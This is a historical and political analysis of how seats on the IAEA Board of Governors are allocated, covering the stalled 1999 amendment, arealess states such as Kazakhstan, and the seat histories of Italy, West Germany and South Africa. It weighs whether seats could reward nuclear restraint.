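In the 1990s the members looked for one package that would settle everything. A Canadian text of 1997 would have enlarged the Board to 41 and abolished the category of states most advanced in the world, so every designated seat would have gone to a state as a representative of its area. The African Group and Morocco put forward rival texts, and the package failed. Japan made a new proposal in 1998, and the Conference adopted it on 1 October 1999 with a change suggested by Slovenia.

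The amendment would expand the Board from 35 members to 43, raising designated seats from 13 to 18 and elected seats from 22 to 25. Members agreed to it after two decades of complaints about privilege, yet it would increase the designated members' share of the Board from 37% to 42%. With today's membership, the average state would get an elected term every 13 years instead of every 14. The main beneficiaries would be the five additional designated states and the states not assigned to any IAEA area, which could finally stand for election.

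Before any of this happens, two-thirds of the Agency's members must accept the amendment. The Board must also adopt a list that places every member in one of the eight areas, and the General Conference must confirm it, each by 90% of those present and voting.

Neither condition is close to being met. The amendment had 60 acceptances in 2017 and 68 in 2025, about one more each year. Meanwhile, the number required rose from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025 because new members kept joining, and two-thirds of the present 181 members is 121. The number required has risen at least as fast as the number of acceptances, so at this pace the amendment will never enter into force. Most of the states that belong to no area have not accepted it either, though it would open the Board to them.

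### Why nobody can agree on the list

The list has to include Israel, which belongs to no area group but would geographically fall in the Middle East and South Asia. In July 1998 Kuwait wrote on behalf of the Arab members that they could accept "any solution" that did not place Israel in that area before a comprehensive peace in the Middle East. Slovenia's change gave them the protection they wanted by raising the majority needed to approve the list from two-thirds to 90%. Four votes against could block it in a full Board of 35, as could 16 in the General Conference if 150 states voted. Any later change to the list would also need consensus within every area it affected.

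Israel appealed to sovereign equality in a 1995 draft resolution. The next year, the President of the General Conference read out an agreed statement that the principle required every member to belong to an area. Iran and Pakistan objected that this was the Israeli resolution under another name. Pakistan had led the 1977 campaign in the name of sovereign equality, and Iran later attacked the Board's quasi-permanent members. Their 1996 objection suggests that governments invoke the principle selectively, though that does not make the principle wrong.

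Putting Israel in Western Europe might avoid the problem. The Group of Friends of Arealess States, governments that have taken up the issue, suggested this in an informal paper that also proposed places for 16 other states. Most of those states, including Fiji, Samoa, Nepal and Laos, had nothing to do with the Middle East dispute. The proposal made no progress. When Mayhew asked diplomats whether a draft list existed, some said that even its existence would be too sensitive to admit, and others said there were several.

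Without a list, no area group has to admit any state. The wording of Article VI.A.1 seems to let the Board get round this by designating an arealess state as one of the ten most advanced in the world, but that is little use to Samoa. In 2023 the General Conference adopted a resolution on restoring sovereign equality by 99 votes to 2, with 16 abstentions, but it could only encourage the groups to be flexible. In 2024 the Friends suggested that a group which had left an application unanswered should give one of its elected seats, on one occasion, to an arealess state, but no group has taken up the idea.

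### Kazakhstan's thirty-year wait

Kazakhstan had a better claim than most to a place on the Board. It inherited more than a thousand nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, and had transferred them all to Russia by 1995. It closed the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in 1991. It is the world's largest uranium producer and hosts the IAEA's bank of low-enriched uranium, a reserve for members that cannot buy reactor fuel elsewhere. Its delegation mentioned the test site and the bank at the General Conference in September 2026, as Omirgazy reported in *Kazakhstan Highlights New Stage of Nuclear Development at IAEA Conference* (2026).

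Kazakhstan joined the Agency in 1994 and spent some thirty years looking for an area group that would admit it. Without one, it had no route to an elected seat. Existing members controlled admission to the groups and had little reason to share their turns on the Board with a newcomer. Abolishing designated seats would not have removed that obstacle, and Kazakhstan's uranium would have counted in its favour under the technology ranking.

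Kazakhstan complained to the General Conference in 2021 and circulated a list of 17 states that belonged to no area group in 2023. Just before the 2025 Conference, it announced that it would run for the Far East seat against the Philippines, whose turn it was under the group's arrangements. Other members feared that the contest would disrupt the meeting. After intensive negotiation, much of it on the floor of the hall, the two sides agreed that the Far East group would admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless somebody objected before the Board met in November. Kazakhstan reportedly asked for a separate ballot from Kyrgyzstan, possibly so that any member wanting to keep it out would have to reject it by name. The Philippines won the seat, and the group later admitted Kazakhstan.

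Kazakhstan's disarmament record had been known since the 1990s, but refusing the country became awkward for the group only in 2025. A government in a similar position might conclude that threatening to spoil a conference works better than giving up weapons.

Membership of a group only lets a state stand for election, and Kazakhstan was not among the 11 states that Yicai listed as winners in September 2026. The Philippines holds the Far East's only reserved elected seat until September 2027, and the group's members will decide who holds it next.

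## The case for using seats to reward restraint

Supporters of using seats as a reward propose that an agency announce in advance that states which hold back from a dangerous capability will earn a seat on its board. Governments would then take the seat into account before deciding. Kazakhstan's long wait for a seat is poor evidence about what such a promise could achieve, because nobody promised it one when it gave up its warheads.

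The argument has three premises: governments value a board seat, an agency can direct seats to states that hold back, and the prospect of a seat changes what some governments do. One inequality covers all three. Let V be the value of a seat to a government, p its chance of getting one if it holds back, and q its chance if it does not. Let C be the cost of holding back, after subtracting every other benefit the government gets for doing so. The promise then changes its decision only if C is above zero and

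(p − q) × V > C

If a state is just as likely to get a seat without showing restraint, promising it one achieves nothing, however much it wants the seat. A government that thinks its survival depends on a bomb would see giving it up as an enormous loss. At best, then, a seat could persuade a government that was already close to renouncing the bomb.

### What governments get from a council seat

The best measurements of V come from the UN Security Council. Ten of its 15 members serve two-year terms and cannot be re-elected immediately, much like elected members of the IAEA Board. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) compared the foreign aid that developing countries received while on the Council with what they received at other times, adjusting for worldwide changes from year to year and for regional trends. Comparing each country with itself removes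 much of the bias that would arise if influential countries were more likely both to win seats and to attract aid.

| Change in aid while on the Council | All years | Years with least news coverage | Years with most news coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the United States, 1946–2001 | +59% | about zero | nearly +170% |
| From UN agencies, 1960–2001 | +8% | no clear change | +53% |

The average increases are uncertain, since the 59% is statistically significant only at the 10% level and the 8% is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The increases in the busiest years are better supported. Kuziemko and Werker ranked years by the number of *New York Times* articles that mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. Countries start campaigning years ahead, before they can know what crises will come up, so whether a term falls in a busy year is largely luck. American aid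 also rose in the year a country won election, peaked in its second year on the Council and fell back once it left. This pattern fits governments paying for votes much better than it fits donors learning about a new member's needs.

American aid in the sample averaged about $26 million a year at 1996 prices, so a 59% increase would be worth roughly $16 million. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland found in 2009 that temporary members also received more financing from multilateral lenders. According to *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, which uses voting data for 1960–2015, the United States pays directly when the American public approves of the recipient and works through the International Monetary Fund when the public is sceptical.

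This kind of money is an awkward reward for restraint because donors pay for a member's support on questions that matter to them, whatever the member did to earn its seat. They can also stop paying, as the United States did after Yemen refused to vote for the use of force against Iraq. If an agency offered seats as a reward, other governments would decide how much the reward was worth.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the IAEA. An IAEA governor has more formal voting power than a temporary member of the Security Council. The Shapley–Shubik index measures how often a member's vote would turn a losing coalition into a winning one. With 35 equal votes and no vetoes, each governor has 1/35 of the power, or 2.9%. Kuziemko and Werker cite an estimate of less than 0.2% for each temporary member of the Council, where the permanent members' vetoes give them nearly all the power. But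 the Board cannot authorise a war. It can report a state to the Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006 and Syria in 2011, and other governments would probably pay much only for votes of that kind. None of these studies isolates the technical assistance that the IAEA gives its members, so they can't show whether governors get more of it.

The prospect of receiving aid also doesn't explain why rich countries want seats. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) reports that states that give more aid are more likely to be elected. Perhaps they give aid to win votes, but generous donors also tend to be well connected, which could also explain their success. Serving gives them access to information, some control over the agenda, and the standing that comes from being chosen by other governments.

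Contested elections to the IAEA Board are rare, but in 2011 Egypt, Libya and Tanzania all wanted the two African seats on offer. The African group could not agree, and the General Conference had to vote. Egypt beat Libya by 87 votes to 28, as Egypt Independent reported in *Egypt defeats 'new' Libya for UN atomic energy body seat*. Libya's ambassador told Reuters he was disappointed that "new Libya", which had just overthrown Muammar Gaddafi, would not have a seat. Gaddafi's government had given up a secret nuclear weapons programme in 2003, but the 28 votes show little sign that members gave Libya much credit for this.

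One benefit of a Board seat goes only to states that have joined the NPT. Under Article VIII.2 of the treaty, printed in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1969), East Germany's law gazette, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every other party that sits on the IAEA Board when the amendment is circulated. A non-nuclear party on the Board therefore has a veto over changes to the treaty. The parties have never amended the NPT, so this power has stayed theoretical, but the drafters did make a seat worth more to a state that had renounced nuclear weapons.

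### The non-nuclear states meet in Geneva

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to IAEA safeguards, while the nuclear-weapon states did not have to accept inspection. West Germany, Italy and Japan resented this. According to the IAEA, non-nuclear states feared that inspections would enable industrial espionage, and they insisted that the nuclear powers' civil plants be inspected too. The CIA's *The IAEA Enters a New Era* (1971) predicted that more than half of all inspections would take place in the more advanced of the states that had renounced nuclear weapons. It also noted a general feeling among non-nuclear states that they had made the major sacrifices.

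A state that gave up nuclear weapons and let inspectors in could reasonably ask for a say on the Board, which supervised the inspectors.

A Conference of Non-Nuclear-Weapon States opened in Geneva in late August 1968, and the nuclear powers could attend but not vote. According to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2025), a declassified official history, the American delegation wanted no resolutions on the IAEA Board but could not prevent them, because developing countries felt so strongly that the Board underrepresented them. The conference adopted two. In Resolution H, which passed by 51 votes to 15 with 16 abstentions, it assumed that the IAEA would re-examine the Board's composition "in the light of its new responsibilities". In Resolution K, an African proposal that passed by 47 to 0 with 29 abstentions,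 it recommended a broader Board that reflected equitable geographical distribution and the views of more developing countries.

Neither resolution cited the renunciation of weapons as a reason to give states seats. The new responsibilities in Resolution H were safeguards under the NPT, so renunciation was indirectly relevant, but Resolution K asked for something that developing countries had wanted since 1956. The IAEA's own General Conference then asked the Board for a review on three grounds, none of which was restraint: progress in peaceful nuclear technology, geography, and the Board's effectiveness.

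Non-nuclear states also gained a way to help write the rules for their own inspections without sitting on the Board. When the Board set up a Safeguards Committee in 1970 to work out the model for inspection agreements, it opened the committee to every member of the Agency, as the IAEA noted in 1972. In the committee, Japan and West Germany failed to get longer notice of inspections, but they did get explicit statements that inspectors would have no role in designing nuclear plants and would try to minimise disruption. After that, states that only wanted influence over safeguards had less need of a Board seat.

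### Italy asks for a permanent seat

Italy had started its own campaign before the Geneva conference opened. In July 1968 it was ready to sign the NPT once it had clearance from the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), according to NZPA-Reuter's *More Will Sign Soon*. Euratom ran its own inspections, and France was the only one of its six members with nuclear weapons. On 7 August the Italian Foreign Ministry told its embassies in IAEA member countries to ask for a review of the permanent seats.

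The *MAE Memo on Italian Initiative to review IAEA Statute* (1968), an internal paper held in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, sets out the ministry's reasoning. Italy sat on the Board for only two years in every six. It considered itself one of the world's leading "civil nuclear powers", and its foreign minister had told the Senate that Italy's advanced position among countries without nuclear weapons justified a permanent seat. The diplomats also thought some existing seats were no longer justified. Belgium, for instance, still qualified as a producer of raw materials because of the Congo, which had been independent since 1960.

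Italy offered, in diplomatic language, to trade restraint for a seat. It gave its embassies in London and Washington an extra instruction to stress that a favourable response could help speed up its ratification of the NPT.

American officials were reluctant because they feared that other countries would make similar claims, that the Board would grow too large to work well, and that it would lose a balance that protected Western interests. Eugene Rostow, the Under Secretary of State, instead suggested a standing consultative committee on NPT matters, with permanent places for Italy and West Germany. The Italians turned this down, partly because the committee would have no effect on the Board's power to decide. A permanent place beside West Germany would have brought Italy some prestige, so the refusal suggests that it also wanted a vote.

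By October the American position had softened because Italy was leading a campaign at the UN for a new committee of non-nuclear states, which both superpowers wanted to prevent. William Foster, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Italian foreign minister that the United States would seriously consider a permanent seat for Italy. In November an Italian diplomat implied that his government might drop the UN proposal if it got the seat. Foster's deputy replied that Italy's solution was worse than the problem. Like Kazakhstan in 2025, Italy got a better hearing by making trouble than by pointing to its restraint.

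### The Board opens a "hornets' nest"

In February 1969 the Board set up a committee, open to all its members, to review Article VI. Singapore's delegate later called the article a "hornets' nest" that was better left alone. By February 1970 the committee had eight competing proposals.

The United Arab Republic, as Egypt then called itself, made a proposal similar to Pakistan's plan to let only nuclear-weapon states hold permanent seats. It proposed a Board of 31, with four seats reserved for the nuclear-weapon states other than China and the other 27 divided among regions. Both countries wanted to reduce privilege to a minimum, not to encourage proliferation, and the nuclear powers were the hardest members to leave out. Pakistan dropped its plan in its own compromise text of June 1970, which again gave designated seats to the most advanced states.

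Italy first proposed four more designated seats and four more elected ones, and its delegate presented the plan as a response to the many newly independent members. Mayhew records that a revised version gained 27 co-sponsors. It became the basis of the 1973 rule, which raised the number of "most advanced" states from five to nine and added ten elected seats. Developing countries would get more places, and Western Europe would get two more permanent ones, which everyone understood were meant for two particular countries.

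The Soviet Union and its allies objected that this gave Western Europe too much weight. The Soviet delegation preferred a Board of 31 and warned that upsetting the political balance of the original Statute could discourage states from joining the NPT. The Board failed to agree, and in July 1970 it sent five proposals to the General Conference without a recommendation.

The Conference debated the proposals in committee and then in a plenary meeting on 28 September. Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland proposed changes to the Italian plan in the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute*. They wanted seven "most advanced" states instead of nine, no more than two designated members from any area, and six elected seats for Western Europe instead of four. Poland's delegate said that the two European states "so eager to become permanent Members" could then be elected and re-elected, and that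 this would amount to the same thing. Italy and its supporters evidently disagreed, since they insisted on designation. The Conference rejected the changes by 41 votes to 11, with 25 abstentions.

During that debate the Soviet delegate, Arkadiev, came closer than anyone else to proposing restraint as a condition. The IAEA's *Records of the Fourteenth Regular Session* (1971) summarise his argument that countries "so insistently claiming permanent seats on the Board" should ratify the NPT as soon as possible. After the vote he added that the Board ought to include more parties to the treaty. His motives were mixed, since the Soviet Union wanted West Germany bound by the NPT, and he coupled the demand with a complaint about countries kept out of the Agency, which probably meant East Germany. The condition was still sensible, but nobody put it into a draft.

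The Italian plan passed by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions, which gave it 86% of the votes cast when it needed two-thirds. Mexico's delegate, who abstained, said afterwards that one advantage of the new text was that it gave quasi-permanent seats to countries "very advanced in nuclear technology". Nigeria, which had wanted the Board opened to countries that were not independent when the Agency began, voted for the plan. Its delegate said the vote was not meant to give any European state a permanent seat, or to contest one. Hardly any of the delegates who explained their votes said that the seats were a reward for giving up nuclear weapons.

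### Who held the new seats in 1973

The amendment took effect on 1 June 1973, less than three years after the vote. Italy and West Germany were among the 12 designated members.

| Designated members in 1973 | Position on the NPT |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States | Parties, with nuclear weapons |
| Australia, Canada | Parties, without nuclear weapons |
| Italy, Japan, West Germany | Signed but not ratified |
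| Brazil, France, India, South Africa | Not signed |

Seven of the 12 were not parties to the treaty. Of the eight without nuclear weapons, only Australia and Canada had committed under it not to acquire them. The General Conference was no stricter about the elected seats. That year's elected members included Argentina, Chile and Pakistan, which had all declined to sign.

The expansion did bring in more states that had renounced nuclear weapons, because most states were renouncing them and the Board had grown by nine seats. But it gave them no advantage over states that had not, so p and q in the inequality were about equal. India could count on its seat whether it joined the treaty or, as it did in 1974, tested a bomb.

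### Did the seats bring Italy and West Germany into the treaty?

Both countries ratified the NPT in 1975, two years after getting their seats. This timing is consistent with a bargain, and the Italian memo of 1968 shows that at least one side had proposed one. The rest of the evidence points mostly to other causes.

Alliance and domestic politics explain much of the timing of the signatures. Italy had decided to sign in the summer of 1968, after the United States assured it that the treaty would not prevent the supply of nuclear fuel for propulsion. Italy changed its mind when the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August. According to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, West Germany would probably have signed too without the invasion, although its finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, was threatening to resign over the treaty. The German government remained divided until the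 September 1969 election brought Willy Brandt to power.

The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *US-FRG Consultations on NPT* (1969) records that at the end of October a German envoy told the US Secretary of State that the new government intended to sign the treaty as soon as possible. West Germany signed on 28 November. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* treats the signature as a first step in Brandt's Ostpolitik, his policy of improving relations with the Soviet bloc. The General Conference did not vote on the Board seats until ten months after the signature.

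Ratification depended mainly on Euratom. Its non-nuclear members did not want IAEA inspectors to replace a European system that already worked. West Germany tied its ratification to the outcome of safeguards talks between Euratom and the IAEA, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *US Embassy Bonn Telegram 15293* (1969). In its statement, reproduced in IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020), the German government announced that it would postpone ratification and that the European Commission would have to negotiate with the IAEA.

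France then held up the talks by refusing to agree on a negotiating mandate. In March 1971 some West German officials thought parliament might reject the treaty unless German industry was assured that the safeguards would give French companies no commercial advantage. Extra votes on the IAEA board could do little to address that concern. The CIA analysts did connect the seats to the safeguards dispute, because they read Italy's proposal as a way to raise Euratom's influence in the IAEA. They expected the amendment to take effect only after the two organisations had reached their agreement.

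This is what happened, though by a narrow margin. Euratom and the IAEA signed their agreement in April 1973, and the new Board rules took effect on 1 June. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 1. Juli 1968* records that the German ratification bill was before the Bundesrat, the upper house, on 6 July. The agreement and the new rules are both possible causes, and they came less than two months apart, so the dates alone are not enough to separate their effects.

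Other countries are a better test of whether the reward of a seat led states to ratify. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands were in the same position as Italy and West Germany over Euratom but got no permanent seats. Belgium even lost its turns in the producers' seats, which the amendment abolished in 1973. Yet all five countries ratified together in May 1975. Japan, which had held a designated seat since 1957, ratified only in 1976, having told others that it would wait for the Euratom states.

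One weakness of this comparison is that the five states ratified together, so the most reluctant could have delayed the rest. Belgium may have been waiting for Italy, and Italy for a seat. The safeguards agreement and Ostpolitik are enough to explain West Germany's ratification. It is unclear from the record whether the seat made any difference for Italy. It may have helped an Italian government defend the treaty at home, and Italian diplomats certainly wanted their allies to think it would.

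The order of events is also a problem for the view that the seats were a reward. Both countries had their seats before they ratified, and nothing in the Statute would have let the Board withdraw designation because a member failed to ratify. From June 1973, then, neither country risked its seat by delaying.

### Did they qualify by technology or by renunciation?

The most damaging objection to using this episode as a precedent is that Italy and West Germany got their seats for being technically advanced, which was the only criterion in Article VI. The Board could have designated them on the same grounds if they had refused to sign the NPT, as it did Brazil, India and South Africa. Italy's later experience supports the objection. It had no seat from 2020 until it returned by election in 2024, although it was as committed to the NPT as ever. *Italy Returns to the IAEA Board of Governors After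 4 Years* (2024), from Italy's Permanent Mission in Vienna, describes the return as recognition of the country's commitment to nuclear safety, security and non-proliferation, but if the seat had been a reward for renouncing nuclear weapons, Italy would have kept it for as long as it renounced them.

The best reply is that technology and restraint are compatible qualifications. A state can hold back only from something it could do, so any rule that rewarded restraint would also select technically advanced states. Italy made its claim in almost exactly these terms in 1968, as a leader among countries without nuclear weapons. On this view, the 1973 rule applied half of the right test, because it selected states for their capability without requiring a binding commitment not to use it for weapons.

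The reply has some force, because the members did not adopt the plans to reserve permanent seats for nuclear-weapon states, which would have made q larger than p. The rule they adopted instead included two prominent non-nuclear states among the permanent members. It was an achievement that the rule did not penalise restraint, but it did not reward restraint either.

To reward restraint, the members would have needed something like Arkadiev's condition. But if the Board had limited designation in 1973 to parties to the NPT, it would have lost France, Brazil, India, Japan and South Africa, as well as Italy and West Germany. Members who thought the Agency needed the leading nuclear states on its Board were unlikely to give up seven of them. Some of the seven might have joined the treaty to keep their seats, but the Board never asked them to, so we cannot know which ones would have.

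## When conduct has cost a state its seat: South Africa and contrasting cases

In June 1977 the Board designated Egypt as the most advanced nuclear state in Africa, ending South Africa's twenty years in that seat. Members wanted South Africa out because of apartheid, its system of racial segregation and white minority rule. They had tolerated its absence from the NPT, as they tolerated India's and Brazil's, and its weapons programme was still secret. A state can therefore lose a technical seat because of its conduct, although in this case the conduct was not nuclear.

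### How South Africa lost Africa's support

South Africa originally held its seat for the joint area of Africa and the Middle East, and for a while it advocated for that area. In February 1961 its delegate told the Board that members had broken an informal promise to give the area a second elected seat. Mayhew records that South Africa proposed two more elected seats to put this right, and that Iraq and Mexico turned this proposal into the amendment that enlarged the Board in 1963.

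Most of Africa was still under colonial rule when the Agency began work. As newly independent African states joined, apartheid made South Africa an outcast among them. The 1973 amendment weakened its position further. It made Africa an area of its own, so South Africa's seat now represented only Africa. It also gave developing countries a slim majority on the Board, as Fischer points out.

At the General Conference in Rio de Janeiro in September 1976, 24 members sponsored a resolution asking the Board to review South Africa's designation. According to the IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-First Plenary Meeting* (1977), Zaire's delegate said that a permanent seat gave apartheid "an air of respectability". He argued that a government that could not speak for black South Africans could hardly speak for the whole continent. He also accused the South African prime minister of "thinly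 veiled threats of nuclear blackmail".

In their text, which appears in the IAEA's *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976), the sponsors argued that the apartheid government violated the UN Charter, had no claim to represent Africa, and did not cooperate with the rest of the continent on peaceful nuclear energy. They left out the nuclear accusation. The Conference's president acknowledged that some members had reservations but saw no need for a vote, and the Conference adopted the resolution on 28 September.

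South Africa replied the same day. In *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (IAEA, 1976), the delegate described technology, uranium production and geographical location as the "sole criteria" for designation. He argued that no resolution of the Conference could change the Board's duties under the Statute, and that the Agency would risk destroying itself if it ignored its Statute.

Also on 28 September, the Conference elected Egypt to one of the floating seats with 67 of the 69 valid votes. Egypt was already a member when the Board took up the designation, and could vote on its own case.

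### The vote of June 1977

The Board's chairman nominated Egypt as the African member most advanced in nuclear technology, "including the production of source materials". The Board upheld the nomination by 19 votes to 13, with one abstention. Fischer, who gives these figures, adds that Egypt's programme was very modest and produced no uranium. He thinks worldwide revulsion against apartheid had made South Africa's removal politically inevitable.

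The Board's membership suggests how the votes divided. Japan and 11 Western countries (Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) held 12 of the 34 seats. With South Africa they make 13, the number of votes against Egypt. All 12 also sided with South Africa in a later vote, in 1979, so this breakdown is probably close to correct, though one or two governors may have voted differently from the rest of their group. The other 21 members were developing countries, Yugoslavia and the Soviet bloc, which would account for the 19 votes for Egypt, one abstention and one absence.

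The 19 votes were 59% of those cast for or against. That was enough for designation, which was an ordinary decision, but short of the two-thirds majority that Article XIX requires to suspend a member's rights.

The change took effect when the General Conference closed on 30 September 1977. Egypt moved from its elected seat to the designated one, as the IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (1977) explains, leaving a vacancy for the rest of its elected term. Senegal won the vacant seat with 75 of the 76 valid votes, according to the IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1978). African states' campaign for more elected seats failed that year, but replacing South Africa freed a seat for a government they recognised as one of their own.

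### Could the Board ask whom a state represents?

The wording of the Statute strongly supports South Africa's reading. Under Article VI.A.1, designated seats depend on how advanced a state is and in which area it is "located". The next paragraph requires the Conference to elect "four representatives of the area of Africa", among others. The drafters thus described elected members, rather than designated ones, as representing an area. The Board could even have ranked South Africa among the nine most advanced states in the world, in which case its seat would have had no special connection to Africa.

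The African states had a better argument based on the rule's purpose. If only technology mattered, the Board could simply take the twelve most advanced countries instead of guaranteeing every area a seat. A regional seat is presumably meant to represent the region's interests, and South Africa was poorly placed to do this for countries with which it had no nuclear dealings.

Still, a rule's purpose does not automatically add a condition to the rule. The drafters may have thought that picking each area's most advanced state would be enough to serve regional interests, without asking whether its neighbours accepted it. They did write a test of conduct into the article on admission.

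A third argument was that the Agency must act in line with the purposes and principles of the UN Charter, which the African Group stressed in the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities*, a 1990 draft resolution. On this view, the Board could not use its discretion to honour a government that the UN had condemned. But Article XIX already allows members that persistently break the rules to be suspended by a two-thirds majority, and a Board that reaches a similar result through designation avoids that safeguard.

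The Board settled none of this. It never announced that a designated member must represent its area. It simply found that Egypt was more advanced. Seven years later the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1984) repeated the finding and, in the same document, listed what South Africa had:

| South African facility or resource | Position in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Uranium mines | About 6,000 tonnes a year since 1980 |
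| SAFARI research reactor | 20 megawatts, running since 1965 |
| Pilot enrichment plant | Running since 1971 |
| Larger enrichment plant | Under construction |
| Koeberg power station | Two 900-megawatt reactors, one already running |

Some of this came after 1977, but South Africa already had the research reactor, the pilot plant and the mines by then. Probably no governor believed the finding about Egypt. Sudan's delegate gave the real reason in 1979, when he said that South Africa had taken sides against all of Africa and was not fit to represent it permanently.

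The Board chose Egypt without changing the words "most advanced", which showed that a majority could interpret them however it needed to. This was convenient for the other designated members, because the Board had created no rule of conduct that anyone could later use against them. The lack of such a rule also made the decision almost useless as a warning, because a government reading the official record would learn only that it should keep ahead of its neighbours in nuclear technology.

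Most members have been content to leave the matter vague. In September 1994 the Philippines asked the Conference to vote on a draft resolution to make designation more transparent. The United States moved to adjourn the debate, and the motion passed by 44 votes to 5, with 31 abstentions, as the IAEA's *Record of the Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1994) shows. South Korea's delegate abstained, although he called the designation process "obsolete".

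### The Conference turns South Africa away

South Africa remained a member of the Agency after 1977 and could attend the General Conference. When the Conference met in New Delhi in December 1979, Nigeria proposed rejecting the South African delegation's credentials, the documents that prove a delegate has authority to speak for a government. The General Committee, which examined the question first, split seven to six with one abstention.

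Before the full Conference voted, Director General Sigvard Eklund reminded delegates what the Agency stood to lose. Inspectors were already checking South Africa's only operating reactor and would soon have two power reactors to check. The Agency had begun talks about safeguards at the larger enrichment plant, and Eklund had visited the country twice in the hope of bringing it into the NPT.

Pakistan's delegate answered that treating South Africa gently so that it would keep its obligations amounted to "acquiescence in blackmail". Egypt's delegate said that the apartheid government also wanted nuclear weapons, which put it in conflict with the Statute. Western governments condemned apartheid but defended the credentials procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Community, argued that the Conference could examine only whether the documents were in order. Finland's delegate argued that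 rejecting the credentials would in effect suspend South Africa's rights, which only Article XIX allowed.

The Conference rejected the credentials by 49 votes to 24, with 9 abstentions, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Eleventh Plenary Meeting* (1980). Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Colombia were among those that abstained. The majority was just over two-thirds of the 73 votes cast for or against, which was large enough for a suspension, although a suspension would also have needed a recommendation from the Board.

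The Board eventually recommended suspending South Africa in 1987, but the Conference never did so. The African Group was still citing the recommendation in its 1990 draft. South Africa lost its designated seat, its place at the Conference and, in 1981, its place on a Board committee on nuclear supply, all without the formal suspension that the Statute provides for.

### Did losing the seat change South Africa's nuclear policy?

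On 29 September 1977, the day before its seat passed to Egypt, South Africa told the General Conference that it did not intend to develop nuclear weapons. The IAEA's *One Hundred and Ninety-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1977) attributes the statement to South Africa's representative, von Schirnding. Weeks earlier, Soviet and American satellites had found what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk admitted to parliament that the country had decided in 1974 to build a small nuclear arsenal and had completed six bombs before dismantling them.

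South Africa decided to build the bomb three years before it lost its seat, when its place on the Board looked secure, so losing the seat cannot have driven the decision. Holding the seat had not kept it in check either. Board membership does not oblige a government to admit inspectors, and South Africa opened the pilot enrichment plant in 1971 and ran it without safeguards for six years while it was a designated member.

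Some evidence supports a more modest claim, that expulsion reduced the Agency's influence over what South Africa did next. In 1976 Zaire's delegate welcomed reports that South Africa intended to put its enrichment plants under safeguards. The Agency sent it a draft agreement for the larger plant in 1976 and 1977, and Eklund still spoke of preliminary talks in December 1979. The talks were then dormant from 1980 until 1984. South Africa also stopped its voluntary payments for technical assistance after 1979, did not try to attend the Conference again in the following years, and by the end of 1983 owed the regular budget $682,115.

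The timing suggests that the rejection in New Delhi did more damage than the loss of the seat. South Africa kept talking and continued its voluntary payments for two and a half years after the Board's vote. The talks stopped soon after the Conference rejected the South African delegation. A government that loses its seat but can still attend meetings has more reason to cooperate than one that cannot attend at all.

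The Agency probably lost little that would have stopped South Africa from building the bomb. The talks that lapsed concerned a plant for making low-enriched reactor fuel, while South Africa made its weapons material in the pilot plant, which the earlier talks had not covered. Inspectors kept visiting the SAFARI and Koeberg reactors because safeguards there rested on separate agreements that also involved the United States and France. South African experts still attended some technical meetings, including one on nuclear power in Vienna in 1982.

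The United States had tried a different kind of pressure in 1975, when it stopped supplying fuel for the SAFARI reactor. South Africa then made the fuel itself, which gave it a civilian reason to run the pilot plant that could also produce material for weapons. If outsiders lost influence over the programme because South Africa was isolated, the fuel cut-off is a more likely cause than the vote over its Board seat.

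### South Africa returns in 1995

South Africa dismantled its bombs, joined the NPT in July 1991 and let inspectors check its account of the programme. It held its first election open to all races in April 1994. Either disarmament or democracy could explain why it got its seat back, and members cited both.

South Africa's new government asked the General Conference to discuss its position. In a resolution of 23 September 1994, the IAEA (1994) invited South Africa to resume all its activities in the Agency and asked the Board to review its designation "in the light of the preceding new developments". Among these developments, the Conference noted that South Africa's disarmament had helped Africa towards becoming a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and it welcomed the Government of National Unity as representative of all the country's peoples. South Africa regained the seat in 1995, and Fischer notes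 that Egypt agreed to the change.

The timing suggests that the end of apartheid was the main reason South Africa returned to the Board. The return came four years after the country joined the NPT and two years after de Klerk's admission, but the Conference acted at its first meeting after a democratic government took office.

Other organisations not concerned with nuclear weapons did the same. The International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates radio frequencies and telephone networks, let the new government resume full participation on 10 May 1994 (ITU, *South Africa to resume its full rights in the International Telecommunication Union*, 1994). The UN General Assembly followed on 23 June (South African History Online, *23 June 1994*). All these bodies had restricted South Africa's participation because of apartheid, and they lifted their restrictions within five months of the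 election.

Morocco's ambassador gave the same explanation in 1996, during the dispute over which area Israel should join. He recalled that the African group had shut South Africa out under apartheid and welcomed it back afterwards, and he called this "a fine example" for Israel in dealing with its neighbours. He was arguing a case, so his account was bound to be selective. But Arab governments had long complained about Israel's presumed nuclear arsenal, so he would probably have mentioned South Africa's disarmament if he had thought it earned the country its seat.

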